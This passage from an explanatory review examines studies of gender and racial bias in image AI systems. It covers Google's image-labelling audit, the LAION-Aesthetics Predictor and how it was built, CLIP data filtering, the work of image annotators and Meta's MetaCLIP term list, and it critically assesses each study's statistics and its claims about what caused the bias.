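Some of the errors may also be in UTKFace's labels. AICIP, the research group that distributes it, says that software called DEX estimated everyone's age, gender and race, and that one person then checked the estimates. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya acknowledge that these labels are approximate, leave out non-binary people and reflect someone else's idea of race.

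### Were the labels for White men more diverse?

To compare how varied the labels were, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya calculated the entropy of each group's labels:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the group's labels that are x, and the sum covers each distinct label. Suppose four men receive four different labels. Each label has a share of 1/4, so the entropy is −4 × (0.25 × ln 0.25) = 1.39. If three of four women are labelled "girl" and the other "blond", the entropy is −(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25) = 0.56. If everyone in a group gets the same label, the entropy is 0.

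The table shows the reported entropies alongside the number of photographs in each racial category, as listed in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024).

| Racial category | Photographs | Entropy, men | Entropy, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,207 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Black | 4,555 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 4,027 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Asian | 3,585 | 4.9 | not reported |
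| Other | about 1,700 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

If Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya used natural logarithms, the labels for White men were as varied as a set of about 365 equally common labels, and the labels for women in the "other" category were as varied as a set of about 110. The researchers call these results the first evidence that the algorithm treated social groups unequally.

However, entropy falls in almost the same order as the number of photographs, so sample size may explain the differences between groups instead. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that this formula, applied to a sample, underestimates the true entropy on average. According to *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013), the error is substantial when the sample is too small for the number of categories. For instance, two photographs can have at most two labels, so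 their entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69, however many labels Google could have given them. When thousands of labels are rare, new ones will keep appearing as a group gets larger.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose 40% of the uploads in each group returned a label that appeared only once in that group. This is plausible, since there were 37 different labels for every 100 uploads overall. In a group of N uploads, each of these labels has a share of 1/N, so together they add 0.4 × ln N to the entropy.

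*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) counts 5,477 White men and 4,601 White women in a slightly smaller version of UTKFace, which would mean 10,954 and 9,202 uploads. If half of the Black people are men, Black men would account for 4,555 uploads. With these upload counts, one-off labels would add 3.72 to the entropy for White men, 3.65 for White women and 3.37 for Black men.

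On these assumptions, group size alone would put White men 0.35 above Black men but only 0.07 above White women. The reported gap is 0.3 in both cases, so the gap between White men and White women is better evidence of unequal treatment. Famous people could account for some of that gap, because each celebrity's name is a separate label, and a collection with more famous men than women would produce more varied labels for men.

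The Miller–Madow correction, described in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023), removes part of the error by adding (number of different labels − 1) / (2 × number of observations) to the estimated entropy. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya could also have drawn random samples of equal size from every group many times and compared the average entropies.

The preprint's abstract says that Google gave "more diverse and positive descriptions of white men". In the journal version's abstract, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya call the descriptions only "more positive". They don't explain the change there, but the group sizes are a good reason to make it.

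### Were they more positive?

The claim that White men got more positive descriptions rests mainly on an analysis of 39 adjectives, such as "beautiful", "smart" and "rich". Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya used multinomial logistic regression to estimate how the odds of getting each adjective, rather than a label outside the list, change with a person's age, gender and race. Each adjective has six coefficients, one for age and one each for being female, Black, Asian, Indian or "other". White men are the comparison group.

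Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. For "beautiful", the coefficient for being female is 2.72, so the odds were about 15 times as high for women as for men of the same age and race. The coefficient for being Black is 1.69, so the odds were about 5.4 times as high for Black people as for White people of the same age and gender.

The table gives some of the statistically significant differences by gender and race. The racial ones are comparisons with White people.

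| Adjective | More often for | Less often for |
|---|---|---|
| beautiful | women, Black and Indian people | |
| handsome | Black people | women |
| hot | women, Indian people | Asian people |
| ugly | Black people, "other" people | |
| good | | women, Asian people |
| bad | Black and Indian people | |
| nice | Asian people | |
| smart | | women |
| rich | | Asian and Indian people |
| poor | women, Indian people | |
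| human | Black, Asian and Indian people | women |

Several of these results fit a hierarchy with White men at the top, but others, such as "nice" for Asian people and "handsome" for Black men, do not. The researchers found no significant difference between White and Black people for "rich" or "poor", or between any racial groups for "smart". They didn't calculate how positive each group's labels were overall, which they could have done by asking people to rate the labels without knowing whose photographs had received them.

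Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya argue that the labels "beautiful" and "ugly" both show a preoccupation with the looks of people who aren't White. That may be right, but then neither compliments nor insults could count against the claim. A better test would be whether labels about appearance of any kind were more common for these groups. Asian people got both "cute" and "hot" less often than White people, which is evidence against this.

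The evidence that Google's labels exoticised women is also mixed. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya report that most of the pictures labelled "hot" showed women who weren't White. But about 59% of the women in UTKFace aren't White, so one would expect most women with any given label not to be White. The regression can't show whether the labels treated these women differently either, because it assumes that being a woman changes the odds by the same factor in every racial group. The superlative labels are more convincing evidence, since they included "hottest hong kong women" and "best african beautiful girls" but none that named White people.

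The results for "human" are the hardest to interpret. This label was more common for men of other races than for White men, and Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya conclude that the algorithm treated White people as human by default. Wolfe and Caliskan drew a similar conclusion about CLIP from the opposite result, which was that CLIP assigned the plain word "person" more often to White faces. Both conclusions could be true, since the two systems work differently, but anyone who accepts both needs to say which result would have shown that White people were not the default.

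Chance could account for some of the differences. The regression has 39 × 6 = 234 coefficients, and if age, gender and race had no effect, about 12 would still be significant at the 5% level. The preprint's appendix marks 63 as significant, so most of them are probably not due to chance. But some important ones are significant at the 5% level and not at the 1% level, including "smart" for women and "bad" for Black and Indian people. If the regression treated the two pictures of each face as independent, it also overstated how certain the results are.

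A large ratio can also come from very few uses of a label. The odds of "ugly" were about nine times as high for Black people as for White people, but the coefficients imply that, at age 30, Google returned it for only about one in 1,600 pictures of Black men and one in 14,000 of White men. With about 9,100 uploads of Black people, the result probably depends on fewer than ten uses of the label. Each is an insult, but there are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

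A large coefficient can also be statistically insignificant, as with "tribal," whose coefficient of 6.22 for Black people is the highest in the appendix. One likely reason is that Google gave this label to few or no White people, which leaves the regression almost nothing to compare. A difference in a label given almost only to one group may therefore look less certain than a small difference in a common label. Reading the labels, which Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya also did, is a better way to find such cases.

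The preprint is inconsistent in places. Its main table lists "sad" as significantly more common for Black and Asian people, while the appendix lists it as more common for Black and Indian people.

### Eighteen technology executives

The researchers then "studied up" by testing the tool on powerful people. They chose nine men and nine women who had founded, led or held senior posts in large technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Sheryl Sandberg and Susan Wojcicki. Google normally recognised these people and returned their names. To prevent this, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya used ten stills of each person from YouTube videos, because Google had not indexed the stills as images.

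Google gave the 90 pictures of men 45 different labels, but the 90 pictures of women only 13. It described the women as "blond" or "girl" 81% of the time. The most common label for the men was "gentleman", at 30%, and no other appeared more than five times. Google identified the person or the person's profession in 22% of the men's pictures and 6% of the women's. It also returned a sexual label for Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo, and a comment on the hairstyle of Bozoma St. John, a marketing executive.

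This comparison avoids two problems with the larger one. The groups are the same size, so the difference in the number of labels can't come from having more pictures of men. All the women are adults, so youth can't explain the label "girl". A woman who ran a large company got the same label as women in the main collection.

However, ten stills of one person tend to look alike, and the evidence comes from nine men and nine women, so a few blonde women could account for many of the "blond" labels. The settings may also have mattered, since the men's labels included "public speaking" and "event". Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya don't say that they matched the videos for setting or clothing. A stricter test would use stills of men and women on the same stage.

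The labels for men weren't all flattering or accurate. Google labeled Jeff Bezos a nerd and Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, a police officer. It also returned "singing" for people holding microphones.

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya describe the exercise as a provocation to make powerful people reflect on the systems they control. It may have that effect, but it doesn't show how these executives made decisions. The researchers also say it exposed the lack of racial and gender diversity at the top of the industry, but anyone could have learned that from who holds these jobs, without using Google's labels.

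### From labels to responsibility

The data show that Google's labels differed by gender and, less clearly, by race. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya use Bourdieu's theory to claim further that the differences reproduce a White patriarchal culture, that this culture came from the training data and from the algorithm's designers and owners, and that the designers and owners are therefore directly responsible for its effects.

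"White patriarchy" is an interpretation of many results taken together, and the gender findings support it best. Labels for women referred to youth and looks more often than labels for men did, and they seldom referred to work, even for the executives. The racial findings support it less well, because group size may explain the order of the entropies and several adjectives don't fit the interpretation.

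The claim about origins is harder to defend because the researchers assumed the link between the labels and the algorithm's makers. They started from the premise that an algorithm, like a person, reproduces the culture that formed it.

The labels may have come largely from text that other people wrote. Google Cloud sells a related service that gives a "best guess" label for an image, inferred from similar images on the open web, according to its documentation. The GDELT Project's *VGKG 2.0 Adds Cloud Vision Web Detect* describes the feature that includes these labels as amounting to a reverse image search over Google Images. If search by image worked the same way, it may have labelled a woman "girl" because that word accompanied similar photographs on the web.

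The wording of the labels supports this explanation. "Black men hair twist" looks like something a person typed into a search engine. Probably no one at Google wrote or approved a list of nearly 18,000 labels in several languages, with phrases such as "best african beautiful girls", although Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya suggest that the designers chose a set of labels containing a strong social hierarchy.

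Some labels may repeat the searches that produced the test photographs. *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017), the paper associated with UTKFace, describes collecting faces by searching Google and Bing for terms such as "baby", "boy" and "15 years old". That collection is smaller than UTKFace, but if the researchers gathered the rest in the same way, Google may have returned an age for a photograph because it had already linked the photograph to a search for that age. The video stills of executives don't have this problem.

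Bourdieu's theory is compatible with all of this, because the web and its users can be part of the algorithm's field. But then millions of people helped form the labels, and the theory doesn't indicate how much came from them and how much from Google. It is also an awkward basis for blame, because people don't choose their habitus. If Google's engineers reproduced the culture that formed them, this explains their conduct but also partly excuses it.

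There is a simpler argument that Google was responsible. A newspaper is responsible for the readers' letters it prints, even though it didn't write them, because it can decide not to print them. Google likewise decided to show the labels and could have tested or removed them. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya argue similarly that designers should prevent harm even if the labels came from users' earlier searches. The argument depends on what Google could foresee and prevent, not on whether its engineers held patriarchal attitudes. To assess it, researchers would need records of what the company knew and which alternatives it considered.

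The theory also implies that the labels affect how people later see themselves and others, but the study has no data on users. An experiment could show people the same photograph of a woman, labeled either "girl" or "businessperson", and ask how competent she looks.

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya collected evidence only about the algorithm's outputs, so their account of its makers and users remains a hypothesis. Bourdieu's theory is still useful for suggesting what to investigate.

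Researchers could test whether the makers' culture affects the labels by training several companies' tools on the same web pages and comparing the labels they give the same faces. If the labels differed little, the makers' culture would matter less than the pages. If one company's tool called women "girl" far more often than the others, its designers' decisions would be a likelier cause.

### Google Images and Google Lens

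Google has since replaced search by image with Google Lens, which also lets people search the web with their own photographs. Lens may treat faces differently, so the audit's findings may not apply to it.

In *From authority to similarity*, Pearce, Borie and colleagues (2026) trace the technical changes behind Google's image searches. When Google Images began in 2000, it relied on words, such as an image's file name and the text near it on the page, and many results were irrelevant. Researchers then proposed ranking images by how much they looked alike. In 2008, for example, a paper with a Google co-author described a method that favoured images that resembled many of the other results. Google later reported that its search rankings used computer vision, which identifies features such as objects, colours and textures.

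Pearce and colleagues argue that this changed what counts as a good result. Google's original search engine ranks pages largely by authority, which it estimates from the number and importance of the pages that link to them. They argue that Google Images ranks results largely by visual similarity.

To test this, they searched for "climate change" and "biodiversity loss" in June 2022, using settings for six countries and translating the terms where necessary. They compared the top 50 results from Google Search and Google Images in each country. For climate change, the United Nations' main website appeared 16 times in Google Search and 5 times in Google Images. Five pictures, including a cartoon of the Earth, filled 29 of the 60 top-ten places across the six countries.

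The repeated pictures don't prove that Google favours similarity, since many websites use the same stock photographs. The contrast between the two search engines is better evidence of Google's influence. Both belong to Google and draw on the same web, so they probably return different websites because of how Google selects and ranks the results. The audit of faces had no such comparison, so it couldn't separate Google's decisions from the content of the web.

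The work by Pearce and colleagues suggests a more specific account of the makers' role than a shared culture does, although they did not study faces or test Lens. If Google chose to label photographs with words that accompany similar-looking ones, that design decision would pass other people's stereotypes on to new faces, whatever Google's engineers believed. Researchers with access to such a system could test this by removing the text that accompanies the similar photographs and checking whether women still get the label "girl".

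## Studies that trace a bias to the making of a model

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya could use only the labels to infer what Google's designers did. Developers of open models often publish code, training data and explanations of their choices, which researchers can use to look for the origin of a bias. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the scores of a program that rates how attractive pictures are, then used such material to reconstruct how its developer made it.

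### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

LAION, which released the public collections of captioned images, is a non-profit that the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021. Its Aesthetics Predictor estimates how people would rate a picture from 1 to 10 if asked how much they liked it. It multiplies each number in the picture's CLIP embedding by a weight and adds up the results, without using the caption. Training adjusts the weights until the totals come close to scores that people gave to other pictures.

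LAION applied the predictor to LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion image-caption pairs, and made a new dataset of the roughly 1.2 billion English-captioned pictures that scored at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this dataset. Researchers often train generators further on a much smaller set, the roughly 625,000 pictures that scored at least 6.5. They also use the predictor to judge generated pictures, so its scores can affect both what a generator learns from and whether its developers consider it an improvement.

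It is unclear how much the predictor influenced recent generators, because developers now disclose less about their data. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, Stability AI says only that it used a variety of data, including "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

### Words in the captions of high-scoring pictures

Taylor and colleagues first asked which groups the captions of high-scoring pictures mention. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

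PMI = log [ P(term and high score) / (P(term) × P(high score)) ]

Here P(term) is the share of all captions that contain the term, P(high score) is the share of pictures that score 6.5 or more, and P(term and high score) is the share of pictures that meet both conditions. A positive PMI means that the term is more common among high-scoring pictures than in the whole collection, a negative PMI means that it is less common, and a PMI of 0 means that it is equally common.

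Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pictures have high scores. The word "garden" appears in 200 captions, 40 of which belong to high-scoring pictures. The number expected by chance is 20, so the PMI is ln(40/20) = 0.69. "Tractor" appears in 50 captions, 2 of which belong to high-scoring pictures. The number expected by chance is 5, so its PMI is ln(2/5) = −0.92. "Car" appears in 5,000 captions, 200 of which belong to high-scoring pictures. The number expected by chance is 500, so its PMI is also −0.92. PMI depends only on the ratio of the actual number to the expected number, so a rare word and a common one can have the same PMI.

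The search for "white" or "whites" found 9,617 captions among the high-scoring pictures, while the search for "Latino", "Latina", "Latinx" and similar words found only 26. Both searches had a PMI of −0.95 because PMI adjusts for how common the words are in the whole collection, where the first set was about 370 times as common as the second. If the logarithm is natural, which the paper does not specify, both sets of words appeared about 39% as often as chance would predict.

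The PMI based on the smaller count is also less stable. Ten more high-scoring pictures with "Latino" in the caption would have raised its PMI from −0.95 to about −0.62, while ten more with "white" would have made no visible difference.

The figure for "white" is also weak evidence about white people. *Who's in and who's out?* describes a search of a similar collection for the same words. In the captions the researchers read, "white" and "black" mostly described clothes, and they dropped both words from their analysis. The low PMI for "white" may therefore reflect only low scores for pictures of white clothes.

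The words "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms and appeared in 15,706 captions of high-scoring pictures. "Man" and "men" appeared less often than expected by chance, as did words for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. Only 102 captions contained "gay", 20 "lesbian" and 9 "transgender". None contained "non-binary", so its PMI, which would be the logarithm of zero, is undefined.

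Taylor and colleagues interpret the result for women as an example of the male gaze, the tendency in Western art to portray women for the pleasure of a male viewer. Their audit offers only limited support for this interpretation. Captions with "woman" or "women" make up about 2.5% of the high-scoring set, and many pictures of women have captions that don't mention gender. Since the predictor doesn't use captions, a word can be linked to high scores only through the kinds of pictures it accompanies. If "woman" more often accompanied studio portraits and "man" snapshots, the same gap could appear even if the predictor gave equally good portraits of men and women the same score.

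The audit's results for paintings count against the male gaze as an explanation. Only 3 of 1,923 nudes scored 6.5 or more, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. A predictor that had learned the preferences of heterosexual men would probably give high scores to nudes more often than to portraits, unless most of the nudes were in styles that it scores low for other reasons. Comparing nudes and portraits within each style would help to settle this.

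A high score is not necessarily good for the people involved either. About 52% of the high-scoring pictures came from 25 websites, including several where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. Taylor and colleagues point out that these artists did not agree to help train generators that may replace them. They also worry that including more pictures of women makes it easier to generate sexual images of women without their consent, though they did not test this.

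### Museum art and the preference for flat pictures

The next part of the audit used 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, whose collection spans many cultures and more than 5,000 years. Only 177 of the images scored 6.5 or more. The table shows results for some of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 5.73 |
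| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 | 5.40 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 13 | 5.06 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 4.93 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 | 4.86 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 4.72 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 4.29 |

Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor scores the world's art by white Western taste. The contrast between European paintings and works from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas seems to support this interpretation, but the paintings are flat, while the other works include many masks, figures, vessels and other objects. The predictor may give low scores to photographs of objects wherever they come from, and Taylor and colleagues themselves mention that it seems to give higher scores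 to flat, figurative art.

European objects offer a better comparison. Only 1 of the 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects passed. At that rate, 6,191 works would have 0.16 passes on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The two departments also have almost identical median scores, 4.72 and 4.71. Greek and Roman art, which Europeans long treated as the model for their own, has the lowest median in the museum and no passes. For objects, the museum results provide no evidence of a bias against non-Western cultures.

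Flatness is not the whole explanation, because only 13 of almost 61,000 works in Drawings and Prints passed. Asian Art had a pass rate about nine times as high. The 60 works that passed there are probably the 60 Japanese woodblock prints that passed, most of them by Hokusai and Hiroshige, who are known for their landscapes. Taylor and colleagues relate these high scores to the West's long fascination with Asian art. That may be right, but if both low and high scores for non-Western art are taken as evidence of Western taste, no result could count against the theory.

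If the 60 are the same works, no Chinese, Korean or Indian picture passed, and flatness would not explain that. But the department also contains objects, which the published counts do not separate from the paintings. A fair test would compare landscapes from China, Persia, Japan and Europe that are similar in medium, colour and condition.

The third part of the audit used 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. Here the biggest differences were between Western painters. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted French street scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or more, as did 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, another painter of cityscapes. One of Pablo Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.5.

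Two painters, Cortès and Blanchard, can distort the figures for a whole genre. About 11.7% of cityscapes passed, compared with 3.8% of landscapes. If all the works by these two painters count as cityscapes, removing them lowers the cityscape figure to 3.9% (163 of 4,218). The predictor's higher pass rate for cityscapes would then be due mainly to their works.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty. This explains the low scores for abstract art, but not why Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushstrokes, had a median score of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 for Realism. At the museum, 1.5% of European paintings passed but only 0.2% of photographs, though many of the photographs may be old and lack colour. The predictor seems to give high scores to conventional pictures of recognisable scenes, whether or not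 they look like photographs.

### How Schuhmann made the predictor

To find out where these tendencies came from, Taylor and colleagues used trace ethnography, a method of reconstructing how a group works from the records people leave behind, without observing them directly. R. Stuart Geiger and David Ribes, who proposed the method in 2011, used Wikipedia's edit history to work out how volunteers had identified and blocked a vandal.

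The records for the predictor were LAION's announcement, the code, the training datasets and their documentation, and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains what he did. The video was unlisted, so search engines did not show it. The researchers found it by searching messages on LAION's public Discord server. The video led them to the smallest of the three training datasets, which the announcement had mentioned but not linked to.

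| | Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Source of the images | Online photography contests | AI image generators | LAION-5B |
| Who rated them | Members of the contest website | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |

About 60% of the training images were contest photographs from 2002 to 2012. Most of the others were each scored by only one person. In SAC, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings, and their taste leans towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric", according to the dataset's documentation.

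The scores also measured different things. Raters for SAC and LAION-Logos judged how good a picture was in itself, whereas members of the photography website judged how well it suited a contest's theme. Photographs in contests about unpleasant subjects such as fear tended to get lower scores, so a predictor trained on these scores may learn to rate gloomy pictures lower regardless of their quality.

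Averaging the ratings removed further information, and the predictor learned only from the averages. If half the raters give a photograph 10 and the other half give it 2, its average is 6, the same as for a photograph that everyone finds fairly pleasant. AVA's creators had kept the full spread of votes for this reason, and found that the photographs that divided people most tended to be unconventional.

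Schuhmann made the remaining decisions largely by eye. He says in the video that he chose the simple design because it "worked best just from visual inspection" and included each dataset once because this suited his "subjective taste". He had lost some of the code for preparing the data and invited others to recreate it. He evidently expected someone to improve on the predictor, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

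The records don't show why he chose these three datasets or what LAION's members think of the predictor's wide use. They also contain little about the raters. Taylor and colleagues infer that the photographers were mostly Western because their website was in English and less than a third of the world's population was online at the time. SAC's documentation assumes that its volunteers lived mainly in the United States and Europe, but nobody surveyed them. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither shows who gave which scores.

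Interviews and long observation could fill some of these gaps. For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl used ethnography in several computer vision labs to study how researchers develop models and build the datasets used to test them. That kind of research requires the labs' permission, whereas anyone can study public records. Taylor and colleagues note that researchers who depend on a company's permission may also find it harder to criticise the company.

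### Resemblance and cause

Most of the predictor's raters were probably Western, and so are most of the paintings it scores highly. Taylor and colleagues also observe that a white Western man designed it according to his own taste, and suggest that its biases are "perhaps" a result. But this resemblance between the makers and the outputs could also arise if the raters' nationality made no difference and the predictor had learned from contest photographs to give high scores to colourful views.

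The phrase "the taste of one man" also overstates Schuhmann's influence. He chose between versions of the predictor by looking at their results, but other people's ratings determined the weights. Some of the tendencies may come from CLIP, whose embeddings are the predictor's input. If those embeddings distinguished two European landscapes better than two African masks, the predictor could not score the masks accurately, no matter who had rated the training pictures.

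The records show that Schuhmann made certain decisions, but to show that one of them caused a bias, one also needs to know what would have happened if he had decided otherwise. Researchers could find out by retraining the predictor without the contest photographs and scoring the paintings again, since all three datasets are public and the predictor is small enough to train with little compute. Portraits now have a median score of 5.90 and abstract paintings 4.94. The photographs would account for most of that gap of about one point if it shrank to 0.2, but something else would have to explain it if it stayed the same.

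Testing the claim about Western taste requires a different experiment. Researchers could ask people in several countries, such as Nigeria, China and Germany, to rate the same training pictures, train one predictor on each country's ratings and compare the predictors' scores for the museum's works. If the predictors ranked the works alike, the raters' nationality would matter little, although all the predictors might still share a bias from CLIP or from the choice of pictures.

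Such experiments cannot explain why Schuhmann chose as he did, but the ethnography can help explain it. The ethnography also shows which decisions are worth changing in an experiment. Someone looking only at the scores would not have guessed that many training pictures had a single rater, or that some scores depended on the theme of a contest.

### What a CLIP filter removes

Data filters provide stronger evidence about causes, because researchers can compare a collection before and after filtering. *Who's in and who's out?* examines 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, a public collection, using the kind of CLIP filtering that LAION had used. The filter keeps a pair if the cosine similarity between picture and caption is at least 0.243, a threshold that 30% of the pairs meet. The paper then compares pass rates, the percentage of each group's pairs that the filter keeps.

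Amazon's face-analysis software found about 11,000 pictures with exactly one face in a random sample of 100,000. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of apparent men than of apparent women. Pictures of apparent men passed the filter at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher, so afterward there were 63.9% more of them. The researchers call this exclusion amplification: a filter removes a larger share of the pictures of groups that already had fewer.

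Among people under 20, girls and young women were more common than boys and young men and also passed more often, while among older people men were more common and passed more often. For race, the most common group did not have the highest pass rate. The researchers used CLIP to match faces to portraits of people who had stated their own race, and labelled 66.8% of the faces White. White faces passed less often than Latino or Black faces, and only Asian faces had a lower pass rate.

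The filter also removed captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" more often than those with other identity terms. It kept captions with the word "queen" more often when they also mentioned women, and captions with "technology" or "career" more often when they also mentioned men. Stereotypical combinations would therefore be more common in the filtered training data than in the full collection.

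The filter caused these changes in the collection, since nothing else happened between the two counts. But this doesn't show that it removed pictures because they showed women or had captions about gay people. Captions are more accurate on some websites than on others, and some groups may appear more often on websites with less accurate captions. The researchers make this distinction and leave the question of why the filter removed these pictures to later work.

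One could investigate this by changing a single word in the caption. Suppose a wedding photograph has a similarity of 0.25 with "a couple at their wedding" and 0.24 with "a gay couple at their wedding". Adding the word "gay" would then push the pair below the threshold, even if both captions were true. Repeating this with thousands of photographs would show how much of the gap comes from the word.

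There is already some evidence of this kind for language. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample and 48% of them passed the filter, so they would make up about 57% of the remaining pairs. A likely reason is that OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. The filter also removed more pairs from non-Western websites than from Western ones, but this gap was smaller among English captions alone. Language therefore seems to explain part, but not all, of the geographical difference.

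Two filters can also work against each other. The CLIP filter kept fewer pictures of apparent women than of apparent men, while captions with "woman" were especially common among the pictures that the Aesthetics Predictor scored highly. The first result is based on faces and the second on caption words, so one can't add the effects together. A developer who used both filters could not work out the final share of women from an audit of either one, and would have to count again after each step.

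Even a complete count of the data would not show that filtering changed the images a generator produces. To show that, researchers would have to train one generator on the filtered pairs and another on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered pairs, then compare their images.

### The people who label images

Companies often pay people to label examples before training a model to recognise particular things. Researchers disagree about how far these workers' views affect the labels. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) argues that annotators' social identity and experience affect how they see an image or a text, and that companies wrongly treat annotators as interchangeable. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) attribute more influence to the managers and clients who give the instructions. They developed this view further when they later argued against reducing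 power to bias.

The researchers gathered their evidence during several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients. The first, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid its annotators the minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The second, in Sofia, used about 60 refugees and migrants from the Middle East and paid them per picture. The researchers watched the work and held 24 interviews, including some with managers of similar companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin firm that uses labelled images.

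In one project, a Spanish client wanted labels for photographs of damaged cars. The annotators in Sofia chose the damaged part from a list, drew an outline around the damage and classified its type and severity. The client supplied the list, the instructions and the software. The annotator who supervised the others did not know what the labels were for. When annotators drew the outlines differently, the company held "alignment meetings" to make their work uniform.

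In one exception, a project in Buenos Aires, a potential client asked the team to count the vehicles at a petrol station and devise the categories themselves. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added others and wondered whether an SUV was a car. Some worried about not knowing what the client expected, and the workers tried to guess what the client wanted even though they were free to choose the categories.

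Miceli and colleagues interpret this using Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a way of classifying the world that people come to see as natural. Their claim about where the categories came from is well supported, because they saw the instructions arrive and watched supervisors enforce them. This is better evidence than a similarity between the labels and the client's presumed opinions would be.

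The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there, so their results may not apply to online platforms where people work alone. Language barriers in Sofia also prevented some annotators from giving detailed answers. Both projects concerned vehicles, and annotators who label a stranger's race or gender may rely more on their own experience, because written instructions can't settle every case.

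Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collect and label images using concepts such as demographic categories and items of clothing. They found that the workers' positionality, meaning their social position and the outlook that comes with it, influenced their decisions. Social biases could result when clients' instructions did not address differences in positionality. Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024), in *Products of Positionality*, had studied how technology workers shape the same kinds of concepts.

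The two accounts are compatible. A client decides that every face must be "male" or "female", and the worker then decides which label fits a particular face. The client's decision affects every picture, while the worker's matters most when a face is ambiguous. Which decision matters more could therefore depend on the task and on how detailed the instructions are.

To measure this, researchers could recruit annotators from several countries and randomly give half of each group brief instructions and the other half detailed ones. Suppose that with brief instructions, annotators in one country label 30% of the faces "Asian" and those in another country label 45%. If detailed instructions reduced the 15-point gap to 2 points, the annotators' backgrounds would matter mainly where the client had left room for judgement. Researchers could then train a model on each set of labels to see whether the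 gap also affects the outputs.

### Meta's list of 500,000 terms

Makers can also influence a model by deciding what to look for, before anyone labels or filters anything. Meta published the list of 500,000 terms that its developers used to select a balanced set of captioned images from the web for MetaCLIP, its version of CLIP, and the list shows which concepts the selection covered.

In *Culture machine*, the media and humanities scholars Munn and Badri (2025) read this list to find out what counts as culture for such a model. They scanned and sorted the entries mostly by hand. They wanted to understand how developers turn culture into data, and chose not to make bias their main subject.

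They found more than 110 languages in the first 100,000 entries, but nearly two thirds of those entries were in English, and many languages had only about a dozen. About 4,000 entries were events whose names began with a year, such as "2002 FIFA World Cup" and "2002 Gujarat riots", and these were mostly about sport and violence. Among political terms, they counted 156 entries for democracy, 90 for communism and 28 for capitalism. They also counted 1,585 films and 1,320 television series, with a slant towards the West.

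These counts are rough. Munn and Badri sorted the list alphabetically, and if they then took the first 100,000 entries, they would have missed most words in non-Latin scripts, which usually come last. They identified films by looking for "film" in brackets after a title. Many entries come from Wikipedia, which adds such brackets only when something else has the same name, so the count would miss most films. They found only one entry that contained both "history" and "war", but a war listed under its own name would not contain "history".

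Munn and Badri argue that the list works together with the model's embedding space. An entry is either on the list or not, but the embedding space has no firm boundaries, so the Cuban missile crisis might lie close to other Cold War events and also fairly near Cuban jazz. They conclude that such models exercise political power, because decisions about what belongs on the list become part of everyday software without anyone noticing them as decisions.

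The published list is direct evidence of what Meta's developers decided to look for. It does not show how that decision affected the model, and Munn and Badri did not test MetaCLIP's outputs. A topic missing from the list may still reach the model through captions that match another entry. A photograph of a Yoruba wedding, for example, could enter the collection because its caption contains the word "wedding".

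To find out how much the list matters, researchers would have to train two models from the same web data, one with Meta's list and one with a list that had, say, 50,000 more entries about African life, and keep the number of training images the same. If the second model recognised Yoruba weddings much more reliably, the list would be part of the cause. If both did equally badly, the web might have too few such pictures for any list to help.

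## Close readings of generated images

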